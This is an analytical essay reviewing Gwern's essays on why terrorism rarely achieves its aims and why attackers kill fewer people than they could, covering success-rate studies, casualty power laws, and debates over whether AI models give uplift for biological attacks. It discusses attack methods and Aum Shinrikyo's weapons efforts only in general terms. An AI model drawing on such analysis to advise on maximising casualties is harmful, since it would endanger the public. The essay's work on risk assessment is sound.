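# Gwern's essays on why terrorism fails, and their use in debates about AI misuse

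## The two essays and the evidence that terrorism rarely wins its demands

Gwern Branwen is the pen name of a writer who publishes long, heavily footnoted essays on statistics, psychology and technology at gwern.net. Two of these essays, dated 2009 and revised since, are about terrorism. In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, Gwern concludes that political aims explain terrorists' behaviour poorly and that companionship and status explain it better. In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, Gwern asks why terrorists kill so few people. Both essays start from the premise that terrorists seldom achieve their stated aims. The evidence for this comes from political science, much of it from one scholar, Max Abrahms.

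*Terrorism Is Not About Terror* began as a post on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users care about reasoning and AI risk. Readers disputed it energetically, and Gwern later moved the argument to gwern.net and added replies to the critics. The LessWrong page now holds an abstract, a link to the essay and the old comments. In one of those comments, Gwern wondered why terrorists so rarely use simple methods, and he expanded that comment into the other essay.

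People who argue about AI misuse took up the essays because they discuss what would-be attackers want, which the idea of uplift leaves out. Uplift is how much a tool such as an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. It does harm only if somebody wants to complete the task.

### The strategic model and the seven puzzles

Gwern's target is the strategic model, the view that terrorists are rational actors who use violence to win fixed political goals. Abrahms (2008), in *What Terrorists Really Want*, states it precisely enough to test. On this model a person turns to terrorism when the expected political gains, minus the expected costs, exceed the net benefit of other forms of protest. Suppose the goal is worth $V$, a tactic wins it with probability $p$, and the tactic costs $c$. Then terrorism ($T$) is the rational choice over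 the best alternative ($A$) when

$$p_T V - c_T > p_A V - c_A.$$

A low success rate by itself cannot refute the model. A group with a 5% chance of winning its demands through terrorism might be choosing sensibly if strikes and petitions gave it only a 1% chance.

Abrahms set seven common habits of terrorist organisations against the model:

1. They do not achieve their stated goals by attacking civilians.
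2. They never use terrorism as a last resort, and seldom take the chance to become nonviolent parties.
3. They reject compromises that would give them significant concessions.
4. Their political platforms keep changing.
5. They carry out most attacks anonymously, which leaves the government nobody to concede to.
6. Groups with identical platforms attack each other more than their declared enemy.
7. They refuse to disband after consistent failure, or after the grievance has gone.

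Abrahms concluded that terrorists are rational people who mainly want close ties with other terrorists. Gwern's summary is that they act irrationally when judged as activists. The two views are compatible, but Gwern's is easy to misread as a claim that terrorists are foolish or mad, which neither writer believes.

Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues welcomed the critique in *What Makes Terrorists Tick* (2009) but thought it overreached. They argue that a strategic view can explain all seven puzzles if it takes account of what happens inside the group, particularly between leaders and constituents. Gwern's footnotes include an example. According to a newspaper history quoted there, rivals of Yasser Arafat within the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) designed attacks like the one at the 1972 Munich Olympics to take power from moderates who were sounding out a two-state settlement. The Munich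 attack looks senseless as a way to win a Palestinian state but quite shrewd as a move against Arafat. Most of the seven puzzles can be read in both ways, so the critique depends largely on the first, which researchers can at least try to measure.

### Counting the wins

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) listed the stated objectives of the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. There were 42, from a Basque state to a break between Greece and the United States. He graded each outcome as a total, partial or limited success, or as no success, and counted total and partial successes as wins. Three of the 42 (7%) were wins. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, drove out multinational peacekeepers in 1984 and Israeli forces in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers, separatists in Sri Lanka, won control of much of the island's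 northern and eastern coast from 1990. Counting limited successes raises the rate to 17%. For comparison, Abrahms cites a 34% success rate for economic sanctions, which most scholars consider a weak tool.

When the coding required judgment, Abrahms mostly favoured the groups. He attributed every win to terrorism, regardless of what else was happening at the time, and did not count it against a group when an attack provoked a response that set back its cause. But his sample was a list of groups active in 2001, so it leaves out those that had already won and dissolved, such as Algeria's National Liberation Front, as well as the many that had lost and disappeared.

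Gwern quotes both the 7% and another figure from Abrahms, 0%, and gets the relation between them wrong. In the essay's telling, Abrahms "backtracks a little" from 0% to 7% by looking at a bigger sample, "42, not 20". Both figures come from the same 28 groups; the 42 are objectives, and several groups had more than one. What separates the figures is whom the groups attacked. Abrahms used an incident database from RAND, an American research institute, to sort the groups by whether their attacks on civilians outnumbered those on military and diplomatic targets. A tally of his list comes out like this:

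| Main target | Groups | Objectives | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military or diplomatic | 9 | 14 | 3 (21%) |
| Civilian | 19 | 28 | 0 (0%) |
| All | 28 | 42 | 3 (7%) |

Hezbollah and the Tigers killed civilians as well, so the 0% covers only groups that *mainly* attacked civilians. It also rests on very few cases. Only two of the 28 groups won anything, and if those two had been picked at random, both would have come from the nine military-focused groups about one time in ten. The Tigers' gain also did not last, and the Sri Lankan army destroyed them in 2009. In a later interview with E-International Relations, an academic website, Abrahms granted that attacks on civilians have won concessions in a handful of cases.

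Abrahms also proposes a mechanism, which makes the pattern more credible than the count alone would. The psychologist Edward Jones found that people infer what someone wants from the effects of that person's actions. If a boy's mother shuts the door and the room goes quiet, he concludes that she wanted quiet. Abrahms argues that when attacks kill civilians, the public likewise concludes that the attackers want to destroy its society, even if they demand only a troop withdrawal, and that governments do not bargain with such enemies. He traces this reaction in Russia after the 1999 apartment bombings, in the United States after September 11, and in Israel during the first intifada.

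*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) addresses a different question with a much larger sample, 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of the groups that ended and whose members mostly gave up terrorism, 43% joined the political process, police or intelligence agencies defeated 40%, and 10%, or 27 groups, won. The 4% that Gwern quotes by way of Abrahms comes from dividing the same 27 by all 648 groups, including 244 that were still active and could still have won, and 136 that had splintered and whose members fought on under other names. The count of victories cannot include Hezbollah, which never disbanded, but it does include an Armenian group that dissolved after the Soviet collapse, although the group had not brought about the outcome it wanted. According to *Does Terrorism Really Work?* (Abrahms, 2011), the literature review that Gwern quotes at length and dates to 2012,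 Audrey Kurth Cronin re-examined these groups in her 2009 book *How Terrorism Ends* and put the share that prevailed below 5%.

The success rates are low on all of these counts, but terrorism is a tactic of weak groups, which also lose when they use other methods. Testing the inequality that defines the strategic model therefore requires $p_A$, the success rate of the alternative. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan provided one estimate by comparing 323 violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. In their 2008 article, nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. This is evidence against violence in general, though, because their violent category mixes guerrilla war with attacks on civilians. Its 26% success rate is far above the overall rates of 7% and 4%, and close to the 21% for the military-focused groups in Abrahms's list. Khusrav Gaibulloev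 and Todd Sandler made a narrower comparison of international hostage crises between 1978 and 2005, and found that hostage-takers who harmed their captives were less likely to get what they demanded than those who did not.

*Do Terrorists Win?* (Fortna 2015) comes closest to the test that the argument needs. In a draft of the paper, Virginia Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University, observes that "terrorism doesn't work" is a causal claim, which studies of terrorist groups alone cannot support. She therefore compared rebels who used terrorism with rebels who did not, across 104 groups in large civil wars since 1989 (Hot Air, *Does terrorism work?*, 2015). She ranked outcomes from total defeat through stalemate to negotiated settlement and outright victory. Defense One's *How Terrorism Prolongs Conflict But Loses the War* (2015) reports her conclusion that the disadvantages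 of terrorism generally outweigh the advantages. Terrorism lets a group hurt a stronger enemy with few resources and makes the group hard to eliminate, but it does nothing to take or hold territory. Rebels do not pick their tactics at random, as Fortna acknowledges, and if the more desperate ones turn to terrorism, their desperation explains some of the difference in outcomes. Her result is still better evidence for Gwern's premise than the percentages Gwern relies on.

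### Objections and replies

Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, reached nearly the opposite result. According to a literature survey at E-International Relations, he found that suicide terrorism produced significant policy changes in 6 of 11 campaigns in his 2003 article and in 7 of 13 in his 2005 book. Abrahms replies that ten of the eleven campaigns targeted three countries, Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey, and that Pape counts small gains as victories. For example, Pape records Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two separate successes, though the number of Israeli settlers grew by 167% over the period. Abrahms adds that guerrilla groups waged six of the thirteen campaigns and account for all the victories. Six campaigns can't account for seven victories, so this is true only if at least one of Pape's successes is rejected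 first. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Pape counts movement towards a group's goals, while Abrahms requires the group to achieve all or most of them.

The same disagreement came up in the LessWrong comments. One critic asked whether England would ever have talked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), or Israel would have given territory to the Palestinians, without terrorism. Gwern answered that a few counterexamples don't refute a statistical claim, and that these were poor ones. The IRA fought for a united Ireland, and Northern Ireland is still British. The PLO has won neither a capital in East Jerusalem nor a right of return. Hezbollah's successes came from guerrilla campaigns and open warfare. The critic then objected that nobody achieves their objectives, including US presidents. Gwern replied by listing things George W. Bush had wanted and got, including tax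 cuts and two invasions.

Gwern wins the exchange about presidents, but the critic has more of a case on the IRA and the PLO than Gwern allows. The Belfast Agreement of 1998 brought Irish republicans into government and led to the release of their prisoners, and the Oslo accords created the Palestinian Authority. Neither group got what it fought for, but a supporter who would have settled for less than the leaders demanded might fairly say that violence had achieved something. (The fact that talks took place doesn't show whether terrorism brought about these concessions or delayed them.) Abrahms anticipated this argument and answered that terrorists and moderates usually share goals and differ over means. In *Better the Devil You Know?*, Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch raise the possibility that terrorism at the fringe of a nonviolent campaign can give the campaign's moderates an advantage.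 If so, counting only the demands that terrorists win for themselves will miss some of what their violence achieved.

In an exchange with Peter Krause for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for international historians and security scholars, Abrahms called the empirical literature "rather united" on the view that terrorism strengthens hardliners. Elsewhere he cites work by Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor, who found that deaths from terrorism in Israel raised local support for right-wing parties. He also quotes Eric Gould and Klor's 2010 article on how heavier attacks backfire, and Gwern repeats the quotation. But the article's main result, based on differences between Israeli localities from 1988 to 2006, is that local attacks made residents *more* willing to give up territory. Attitudes hardened only above a certain level of violence. People did vote more for the right, but the right-wing parties had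 themselves moved towards concessions. Gould and Klor did not test whether peaceful pressure would have done better, and a shift in opinion falls far short of a Palestinian state. Even so, their result is the most serious evidence against the claim that terrorism hardens opinion, and a reader of Gwern's essay would think it supports that claim.

A different objection is that terrorism's political failure matters less than it seems. Abrahms separates *outcome goals*, the political changes a group says it wants, from *process goals*, the things that keep a group going, such as publicity, recruits, morale and spoiled peace talks. He agrees that terrorism often achieves process goals. Arafat addressed the United Nations General Assembly in November 1974, about two years after the Munich attack. The survey *The effectiveness of terrorism* describes terrorism as largely ineffective at producing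 substantive political change but very often successful as communication. Abrahms and Gwern treat the process goals as support for their view, since these goals suggest that groups care more about themselves than about their cause. But a group that wants to survive and uses violence that helps it do so is behaving rationally, which makes it harder to dismiss terrorists as people who cannot match means to ends.

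Some writers go further and count the target's overreaction as a win, but if both concession and escalation count as success, terrorism cannot fail. Abrahms answered these writers in Cato Unbound's *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?* (2010). Al-Qaeda wanted American troops out of the Persian Gulf, and after September 11 the United States increased its presence there fifteenfold. Abrahms says that observers who decided al-Qaeda must have planned this made the mistake of inferring its goal from the result, as in the example of the boy and the door.

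A similar worry applies to Abrahms's own definition. He reserves "terrorism" for attacks on civilians by non-state groups and classes attacks on soldiers as guerrilla warfare. *Terrorism Success Stories Revisited* therefore does not count the classic counterexamples of the Irgun in British Palestine, the African National Congress and Hezbollah as victories for terrorism, because all three concentrated on military and other government targets. This would be circular if Abrahms classified groups after seeing whether they won, but he avoided this in the 2006 study by using target counts from the RAND database. His definition does narrow the thesis to the claim that killing civilians is a poor way to coerce a government, which leaves open how often armed groups that governments call terrorist get their way.

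### The Taliban and Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham

Two such groups, both of which had bombed civilians for years, have taken capitals since the studies came out. The Taliban entered Kabul in August 2021, after capturing districts and then provincial capitals from the Afghan army that summer as American forces withdrew. In late 2024 Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which grew out of al-Qaeda's former Syrian branch, Jabhat al-Nusra, led an offensive that took Aleppo, Hama, Homs and finally Damascus in under two weeks.

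The Taliban and HTS won by beating or outlasting armies and taking territory, which Fortna says terrorism cannot do, and both benefited when their opponents lost foreign support. Neither victory shows a government giving in because its civilians were dying. If Abrahms's table were updated, HTS would presumably go in the military row as a total success, which would raise the overall rate to 4 in 43, or 9%, and leave the civilian row at zero. The Afghan Taliban would not appear because they were not on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations when they took Kabul, so the sample depends heavily on American policy.

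Looser versions of the thesis hold up less well. Jones and Libicki found that no religious group that had ended since 1968 had done so through victory, and they put al-Qaeda's chance of overthrowing any government close to zero. HTS had broken with al-Qaeda well before 2024, but its origins make that forecast look overconfident. Gwern's aside that guerrilla movements also have a poor record is harder to defend now that the Taliban have taken Kabul and HTS has taken Damascus, though two cases are too few to establish a success rate. If terrorism makes a group hard to eliminate, as Fortna found, it may also keep some groups alive until a patron withdraws or a regime weakens, so that achieving process goals leads to achieving outcome goals ten or twenty years later. Studies that assess a campaign at a fixed date will tend to miss this.

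### What a success rate leaves out

Even if the narrow thesis is right and attacks on civilians almost never extract concessions, they could still kill many people. Abrahms distinguishes strategic effectiveness, whether a group gets its policy, from combat effectiveness, the damage it inflicts, and he studies only the first. For Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, he lists a single objective, a utopian society in Japan, and grades the outcome "no success". The number of people killed does not affect that grade.

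A poor record might still deter people, but only those who want concessions and know the record. According to figures Gwern quotes, unknown perpetrators carried out 64% of terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and the mid-2000s. An unclaimed attack can still have a political purpose, particularly where everyone can guess who was behind it. But some attackers want revenge, notoriety or as many deaths as possible and demand nothing from any government, so the 7% and 0% success rates in Abrahms's table do not apply to them.

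## Why attackers do less harm than they could

In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, Gwern argues that ordinary people with little preparation could kill far more people than most terrorists do, and that terrorists know this but hardly ever act on it. He allows that stupidity or fanaticism might explain one group's choices, but not those of nearly every group over such a long period. He concludes that most terrorists mainly want something other than deaths.

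### The casualty record

Most recorded attacks hurt nobody. *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, by the computer scientists Clauset and Young, covers 19,907 attacks in 187 countries between 1968 and 2004, of which only 7,088 (36%) killed or injured anyone. The share depends on what the database includes. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a later version, in which 10,878 of 28,445 attacks (38%) caused casualties. Among the roughly 8,500 added records, the share was 44%. Not all the attacks without casualties were failures, since someone who bombs an empty building at night may have meant to hurt nobody.

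Some of Gwern's comparisons are exaggerated. He writes that on a bad day Stalin or Mao could have killed more people than international terrorism did in two centuries. In a footnote, he puts Mao's toll at no more than 960,000 a year, an average of about 2,600 a day, fewer than died on September 11.

Gwern mainly compares terrorists with mass murderers who acted alone, several of whom killed dozens of people after preparing for a few days or less. But he takes these murderers from the top of a list sorted by number of victims and compares their attacks with typical terrorist attacks, even though many lone attackers kill nobody. Several people near the top of the list also had political motives, including Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. These cases support Gwern's premise that killing many people requires little skill, but they also show that some terrorists do kill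 many people.

The essay has many stories of bungling. Police caught one of the men behind the 1993 World Trade Center bombing when he went back for the deposit on a rented truck. A British extremist encrypted his messages with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and rejected the modern alternative because unbelievers knew about it. Gwern also quotes better evidence from Brian Michael Jenkins of RAND. Of 32 jihadist plots uncovered in the United States in the decade after September 11, only ten had anything like an operational plan, and six of those were FBI stings.

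Attackers' ineptitude is a problem for Gwern's conclusion, because if it causes their attacks to fail, a low death toll is weak evidence of how many people they wanted to kill. Gwern answers that the simplest methods require no competence, so ineptitude can't explain why groups keep choosing harder ones. He thinks they choose the harder methods for social reasons.

### Company and status

Gwern argues that people join terrorist groups for friendship and status, and then favour elaborate attacks because friends enjoy talking about them. A dull but deadlier plan might require years of training and separation from the group, which he writes would "spoil the fun." Abrahms has a similar theory, which Schneier compares in *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists* to the reasons young people join street gangs.

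Most of the evidence, which Gwern collects in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, concerns how people join. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, studied about 172 members of the global jihadist movement and found that nearly two thirds had joined with a group of friends or had a longtime friend who was already a member. This is good evidence about how people joined that movement but weaker evidence about why, since Sageman relied on open sources and had no comparison group, and people also join churches and political parties through friends. A secret organisation has an extra reason to recruit through friends, who can vouch that a newcomer isn't an informer.

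Gwern also takes from Abrahms a larger set of interviews, in which 1,100 terrorists in Turkey were asked directly why they had joined. They were ten times as likely to say that their friends were members as to cite the group's ideology. But people often misreport their own reasons, and a member who hopes for leniency has an incentive to blame his friends.

Other studies that Gwern quotes give politics a larger role than he does. Randy Borum's 2004 review of the psychology of terrorism lists injustice, identity, and belonging as recurring factors, and a sense of injustice is at least partly political. Mauricio Florez-Morris found that Colombian guerrillas stayed in their groups for social and practical reasons, but also because of shared beliefs. Financial records from al-Qaeda in Iraq suggest that members gave up at least half their lifetime income by joining. This is evidence against greed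 as a motive, but we can't tell from it whether members joined for their beliefs or for companionship.

The most memorable evidence is the story of Black September, the unit of Arafat's Fatah movement that carried out the Munich attack. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman heard it from a senior Fatah general. When Fatah's leaders wanted to shut the unit down in 1973, they brought about a hundred young women to Beirut to meet its members. Each man who married received $3,000, an apartment and a nonviolent job, with another $5,000 if the couple had a baby within a year. According to the general, every member married, and afterwards none would travel abroad for fear of being arrested and losing his family. The only source is this unnamed general, who was describing his own success. Even if the story is accurate, marriage alone may not be why the members stopped, since they also gained an income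 and a home, and their commanders had already decided to end the campaign.

The evidence that friendship draws people into terrorist groups is fairly strong. But Gwern also uses friendship to explain low death tolls, and for that he offers little beyond the observation that elaborate plots are more fun to discuss. Leaders usually choose the targets, and their aims may differ from those of recruits. Friendship can also make people more dangerous. The psychologist Ariel Merari found that organisations prepared Palestinian suicide bombers in cells of three to six, where trainers cultivated a mutual commitment to die.

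### The shortage of fanatics

In an appendix to *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, Gwern extends the argument to people who claim to hate an institution but do almost nothing to destroy it. He imagines a hundred otherwise ordinary people who would give up everything, including their lives, for one destructive aim, and argues that even a very powerful institution could not survive them. Such people hardly exist, because most people value comfort and their own lives more than any cause. Groups that do form lose much of their strength to coordination problems, since members want different things and leaders can't watch everyone.

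There is some evidence that devoted and capable recruits are scarce. The sociologist Charles Kurzman, whom Gwern quotes, reports what US officials said after the capture of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organised the September 11 attacks. They said that nineteen hijackers were the most he had been able to find and send, and that al-Qaeda dropped plans for a simultaneous attack on the West Coast because it lacked qualified people. Mohammed had earlier boasted to a journalist that al-Qaeda had scores of volunteers for suicide missions. The CIA had tortured Mohammed, so any part of the officials' account that came from him deserves caution, but the account fits the small number of attacks that followed.

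Gwern ends the appendix by asking whether the shortage will last. He suggests that drugs, electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, or the editing of a human mind copied into a computer might one day produce fanatics. All of these would work by increasing devotion, but a tool that let three people do the work of thirty would ease the coordination problem without making anyone more fanatical.

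### Other reasons for low death tolls

Philip Bobbitt, a legal scholar, suggests in *Terror and Consent* that terrorists prefer spectacular attacks because they make better propaganda, even if other methods would kill more people. Gwern replies that a less spectacular campaign could frighten people more. As evidence, he recalls that a series of letter attacks that killed five Americans in autumn 2001 at least doubled the fear that followed September 11. But the two came within weeks of each other, so one person's memory can't show how much fear each caused.

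Bobbitt and Gwern agree that deaths are not the main goal. But publicity is a process goal that a group can rationally pursue, so the low death tolls fit a strategic explanation at least as well as a social one. Leaders also sometimes hold back for strategic reasons. In the months before his death, Osama bin Laden told his lieutenants to stop targeting Western civilians because the attacks were not influencing Western governments, according to a news report that Gwern quotes from Abrahms.

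Other leaders may want more deaths than their organisations can deliver. Middlemen skim money, and leaders who suspect them demand receipts. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then bin Laden's deputy, criticised operatives in Yemen for buying a new fax machine when a used one would have done. Members of Italy's Red Brigades spent more time on paperwork than on attacks or training. Al-Qaeda in Iraq spent most of its money on personnel, including payments to the families of dead and imprisoned members. This helps explain why rich groups get so little violence for their money, but it doesn't apply to someone acting alone, who has nobody to supervise.

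Policing also skews the record toward smaller attacks than people planned, because ambitious plots take longer and involve more people, which gives the police more chances to find them. Its effect on attackers' skill is less clear. Clauset and colleagues cite Bruce Hoffman's argument that governments capture the attackers who fail to learn from others' mistakes, which leaves the most capable at large.

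Finally, attackers may not have thought of the deadlier methods. One kind of low-skill attack became common in Europe only in the mid-2010s, though the means had been widely available for most of a century. A product-tampering case in Chicago in 1982 set off a wave of imitations, though the crime had been possible for decades. If attackers are limited by a lack of ideas, publicising ideas is dangerous, and low death tolls in the past are weak evidence that future tolls will be low.

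But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because Al-Qaeda's propagandists recommended the low-skill method before it caught on, and commentators had asked in public why terrorists didn't use such methods. It seems to have caught on because people saw others succeed with it at a time when the Islamic State was urging supporters to kill in any way they could. This weakens Gwern's inference, because it shows that attackers can become deadlier quite quickly when a method becomes familiar and somebody encourages them to use it.

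### Engineers and Aum Shinrikyo

The stories of bungling also have to be reconciled with evidence that many terrorists are well educated. In *Engineers of Jihad*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog examined the education of 335 violent extremists and found engineers heavily over-represented. Peter Bergen summarises their work in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. He and Swati Pandey also studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, including September 11, and found that more than half had attended university and all the masterminds had degrees.

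Bergen and Pandey chose attacks that had succeeded, so their sample shows who carries out the worst ones. Gwern's anecdotes and Jenkins's list are mostly about people who failed, so both accounts can be accurate. An engineering degree doesn't teach anyone to keep a secret or lead a clandestine team, but the successful attackers who had one show that a shortage of technical education can't explain low tolls everywhere.

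Aum Shinrikyo is the strongest evidence that education and money are not enough to kill on a large scale. The sect had tens of thousands of followers, recruited scientists and held hundreds of millions of dollars. In a passage from *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that Gwern appends to his essay, Steven Pinker writes that Aum failed in ten attempts to use biological weapons. It then released a chemical weapon in the crowded Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but by Bergen's account its chemical weapons were still crude.

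Aum is partly evidence against Gwern's inference, because its members kept trying to kill people on a large scale and the low toll reflects the limits of their ability. But Aum also chose an exotic method when simpler ones would probably have killed more, which supports him. Bergen makes this comparison with two American cases. The gunman who murdered 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016 had no training from a terrorist group, yet he killed about ten times as many as the government weapons researcher whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters. For most of the period these studies cover, advanced weapons were a poor choice for anyone who wanted a high toll, because they were difficult to make and use. That could change even if attackers' aims stay the same.

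### The heavy tail

The low death toll of a typical attack is also a poor guide to the worst attacks, because terrorism has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, extreme attacks account for much of the total harm. In the data that Clauset and colleagues used, 9,101 attacks killed at least one person. These attacks killed 4.35 people on average, and the deadliest, in New York on September 11, killed 2,749. From about 12 deaths upwards, the chance that an attack kills more than $x$ people falls roughly as $x^{-1.38}$, so a toll ten times as high is about 24 times as rare. The 547 attacks in that range make up 6% of the deadly attacks, but they caused something like 60% of the deaths, as estimated from the fitted curve.

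Gwern calls September 11 a fluke and notes that bin Laden had expected far fewer deaths. Yet the fitted curve implies about 1.2 attacks with more than 1,000 deaths in a sample of this size, and there was one. Even if the hijackers were lucky, an attack on that scale fits the pattern of smaller attacks. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) compares the method to seismology, where researchers use the frequency of small earthquakes to help understand large ones. *Terrorism Is Not Effective* itself includes a passage in which Pinker explains the heavy tail and warns that an attack killing millions is consistent with it, which could be used to object to the essay's reassurance.

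Clauset and colleagues propose a simple mechanism. Longer planning makes an attack deadlier, but every extra week gives the police another chance to find the plot and the plotters another chance to lose their nerve. Suppose that the deaths an attack would cause grow with planning time $t$ as $e^{kt}$. Suppose also that something stops the planning at a constant rate $r$, and that the plotters then either carry out what they have ready or, in a fixed share of cases, do nothing. An attack that goes ahead kills more than $x$ people only if the planning lasted longer than $(\ln x)/k$, so

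$$P(\text{deaths} > x) = e^{-r(\ln x)/k} = x^{-r/k}.$$

This is a power law, and its tail gets thicker as $k$ rises or $r$ falls. (Clauset and colleagues print the formula with the ratio of the two rates inverted, which would make the tail thinner when planning becomes more productive. The version here follows from the assumptions above.) The table shows two cases, with illustrative exponents on either side of the measured 1.38.

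| | $r/k = 1.5$ | $r/k = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Median deaths per attack | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Mean deaths per attack | 3 | 6 |
| Attacks per 100,000 with over 100 deaths | 100 | 400 |
| Attacks per 100,000 with over 1,000 deaths | 3 | 25 |
| Attacks per 100,000 with over 10,000 deaths | 0.1 | 1.6 |

In the right column, $k$ is 25% higher than in the left, so plotters need 20% less time to prepare an attack of any given size. Attacks with more than 1,000 deaths are eight times as common.

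The model is crude, and Pinker's own examples don't fit steady exponential growth very well. He says that a lone suicide bombing takes days or weeks to plan and usually kills fewer than ten people, that the 2004 Madrid bombings took six months and killed about 200, and that September 11 took two years and killed 3,000. Deaths rose at least twentyfold over the first six months of planning and only fifteenfold over the next eighteen. If growth slows in this way, the model's tail is thinner than a power law. The tail in the data exists whatever the mechanism, but it comes from attacks that killed at most a few thousand people, and every weapon and target has some upper limit. The curve therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of a million deaths. Chemical and biological weapons appear to have the thickest tail of any weapon type, but that estimate is especially weak. It is based on 19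 attacks, and Clauset and colleagues say that the casualty count for the largest, in Tokyo, is too high.

Faster planning also thickens the tail only if the police don't speed up as much, since the exponent depends on the ratio of the two rates. Clauset and colleagues found that the frequency of the most severe attacks hardly changed between 1977 and 2006, although mobile phones and the internet arrived in those years. Perhaps these tools helped both sides about equally, or perhaps planning time was never the main constraint. If a future tool did help attackers more, it would be hard to tell from the typical attack, since the median in the table rises only from 1.6 deaths to 1.8.

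## How the essays are used for and against fears of AI misuse

Explicit references to the essays seem to be rare in debates about AI. The clearest example is a January 2024 LessWrong thread about a RAND study. The study found that access to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, made no significant difference to the quality of plans for a biological attack. One commenter linked to the stories of bungling in *Terrorism Is Not Effective* and asked whether LLMs might still help real terrorists, "who are notoriously incompetent", even if they did not help RAND's researchers. StellaAthena answered that this misrepresented Gwern, who argues that terrorists are not trying to kill as many people as they can and makes no claims about their scientific competence. The next person to reply agreed that this was Gwern's main point, but noted that he also calls most terrorists incompetent,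 and asked what would happen if a group had one earnest member, or if a chatbot both encouraged someone to attack and gave them a better plan.

### Competence in Gwern's essay

StellaAthena is right that Gwern's conclusion doesn't rest on terrorists being inept, but his abstract does call most of them "incompetent, impulsive" and badly prepared. Most of his stories of bungling involve carelessness, such as the Oklahoma City bomber driving away without licence plates. He includes little about scientific ability beyond Steven Pinker's remark, in the passage Gwern appends, about "typically bungling amateur labs". Gwern is a fair source for the claim that terrorists are careless, but the claim that they would also be bad at biology needs other evidence.

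The first commenter's inference about the RAND study doesn't depend on Gwern's essays. People who already know how to plan have less to gain from advice, so a null result for capable researchers may not hold for anyone else. But novices may get less out of the same advice, because they can't tell when a model is wrong. Only tests with novices can show which effect is larger.

The idea of a chatbot as an encouraging companion fits Gwern's theory that people become terrorists for company, since a companion that is always available might draw in some who would never have found a group. It is less clear that a better plan from a chatbot would make much difference, because terrorists have ignored good advice before. In a transcript that Gwern quotes, an Islamic State handler recommended a deadlier method that required learning a new skill to a recruit named Riaz Khan. Khan, who ended up killing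 nobody, answered that learning takes time and that he wanted to go to paradise that night.

LessWrong users had a similar exchange in 2023 about how much Llama 2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify), could help people with biological weapons. One commenter argued that if Llama 2 could give accurate instructions, they must already be easy to find. Another objected that a model saves people from piecing instructions together and judging which sources to trust. A further reply, which did not name Gwern, described terrorists as "often not very bright, conscientious, or creative". The commenter then wrote that people on the site may *overestimate* the harm of spreading information that is already public, though the rest of the sentence, about "giving scary ideas to scary people", suggests that they meant "underestimate". Their description of terrorists would support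 either claim.

Gwern does not seem to have taken a side in the debate about AI misuse. His website's index page for terrorism, *‘terrorism’ tag*, lists both essays but nothing by him with a title about AI misuse. The other writers discussed below make arguments similar to his without citing him.

### Two conclusions from the same record

The reassuring argument starts from Gwern's point that killing dozens of people takes no special knowledge. Since hardly anyone does it, people must lack the will, which information doesn't supply. In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, Gwern adds that there are far fewer terrorists than one might expect, even in a movement as well known as al-Qaeda. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz sums up the argument in *On The Adolescence of Technology* as "People Don't Do Things".

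The argument for fearing AI misuse is that some people want to kill on a large scale, many of them have failed because they were careless or unskilled, and AI could supply the competence they lack.

These arguments mostly concern attacks of different sizes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Many people are able to kill dozens, so the small number of such attacks is good evidence that few people want to carry them out. Few people have been able to kill many thousands, so the record can't show how many of those willing to kill dozens would go that far if they could. Gwern's examples of efficient lone murderers all belong to the smaller scale, since none killed many more than a hundred people.

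Gwern's claim that terrorists prefer "exotic & difficult" attacks can also support alarm. If they choose hard methods because these are exciting, and fail because they are hard, then a tool that makes hard methods easier helps with exactly the attacks they already like. (Gwern's own example of an exotic method is bombing, so extending the claim to biological weapons is a stretch, though Aum Shinrikyo did try them.)

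In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue that terrorists have historically favoured accessible and reliable technologies, and they find limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operations. Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian likewise expect a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. They quote Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin's complaint about speculative worst cases, so the two assessments are not fully independent. And if terrorists avoid harder methods because these are inaccessible and unreliable, they could adopt them once AI makes them easier to use and more reliable.

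### Amodei on ability and motive

The most prominent version of the argument for alarm is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He reasons that someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career, and so has a lot to lose and little reason to kill strangers. The disturbed loner who does want to kill usually lacks the training and discipline. Ability and motive may therefore be negatively correlated, and Amodei fears that AI will end this correlation by guiding an average person through the work over weeks or months. He acknowledges exceptions, including the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years.

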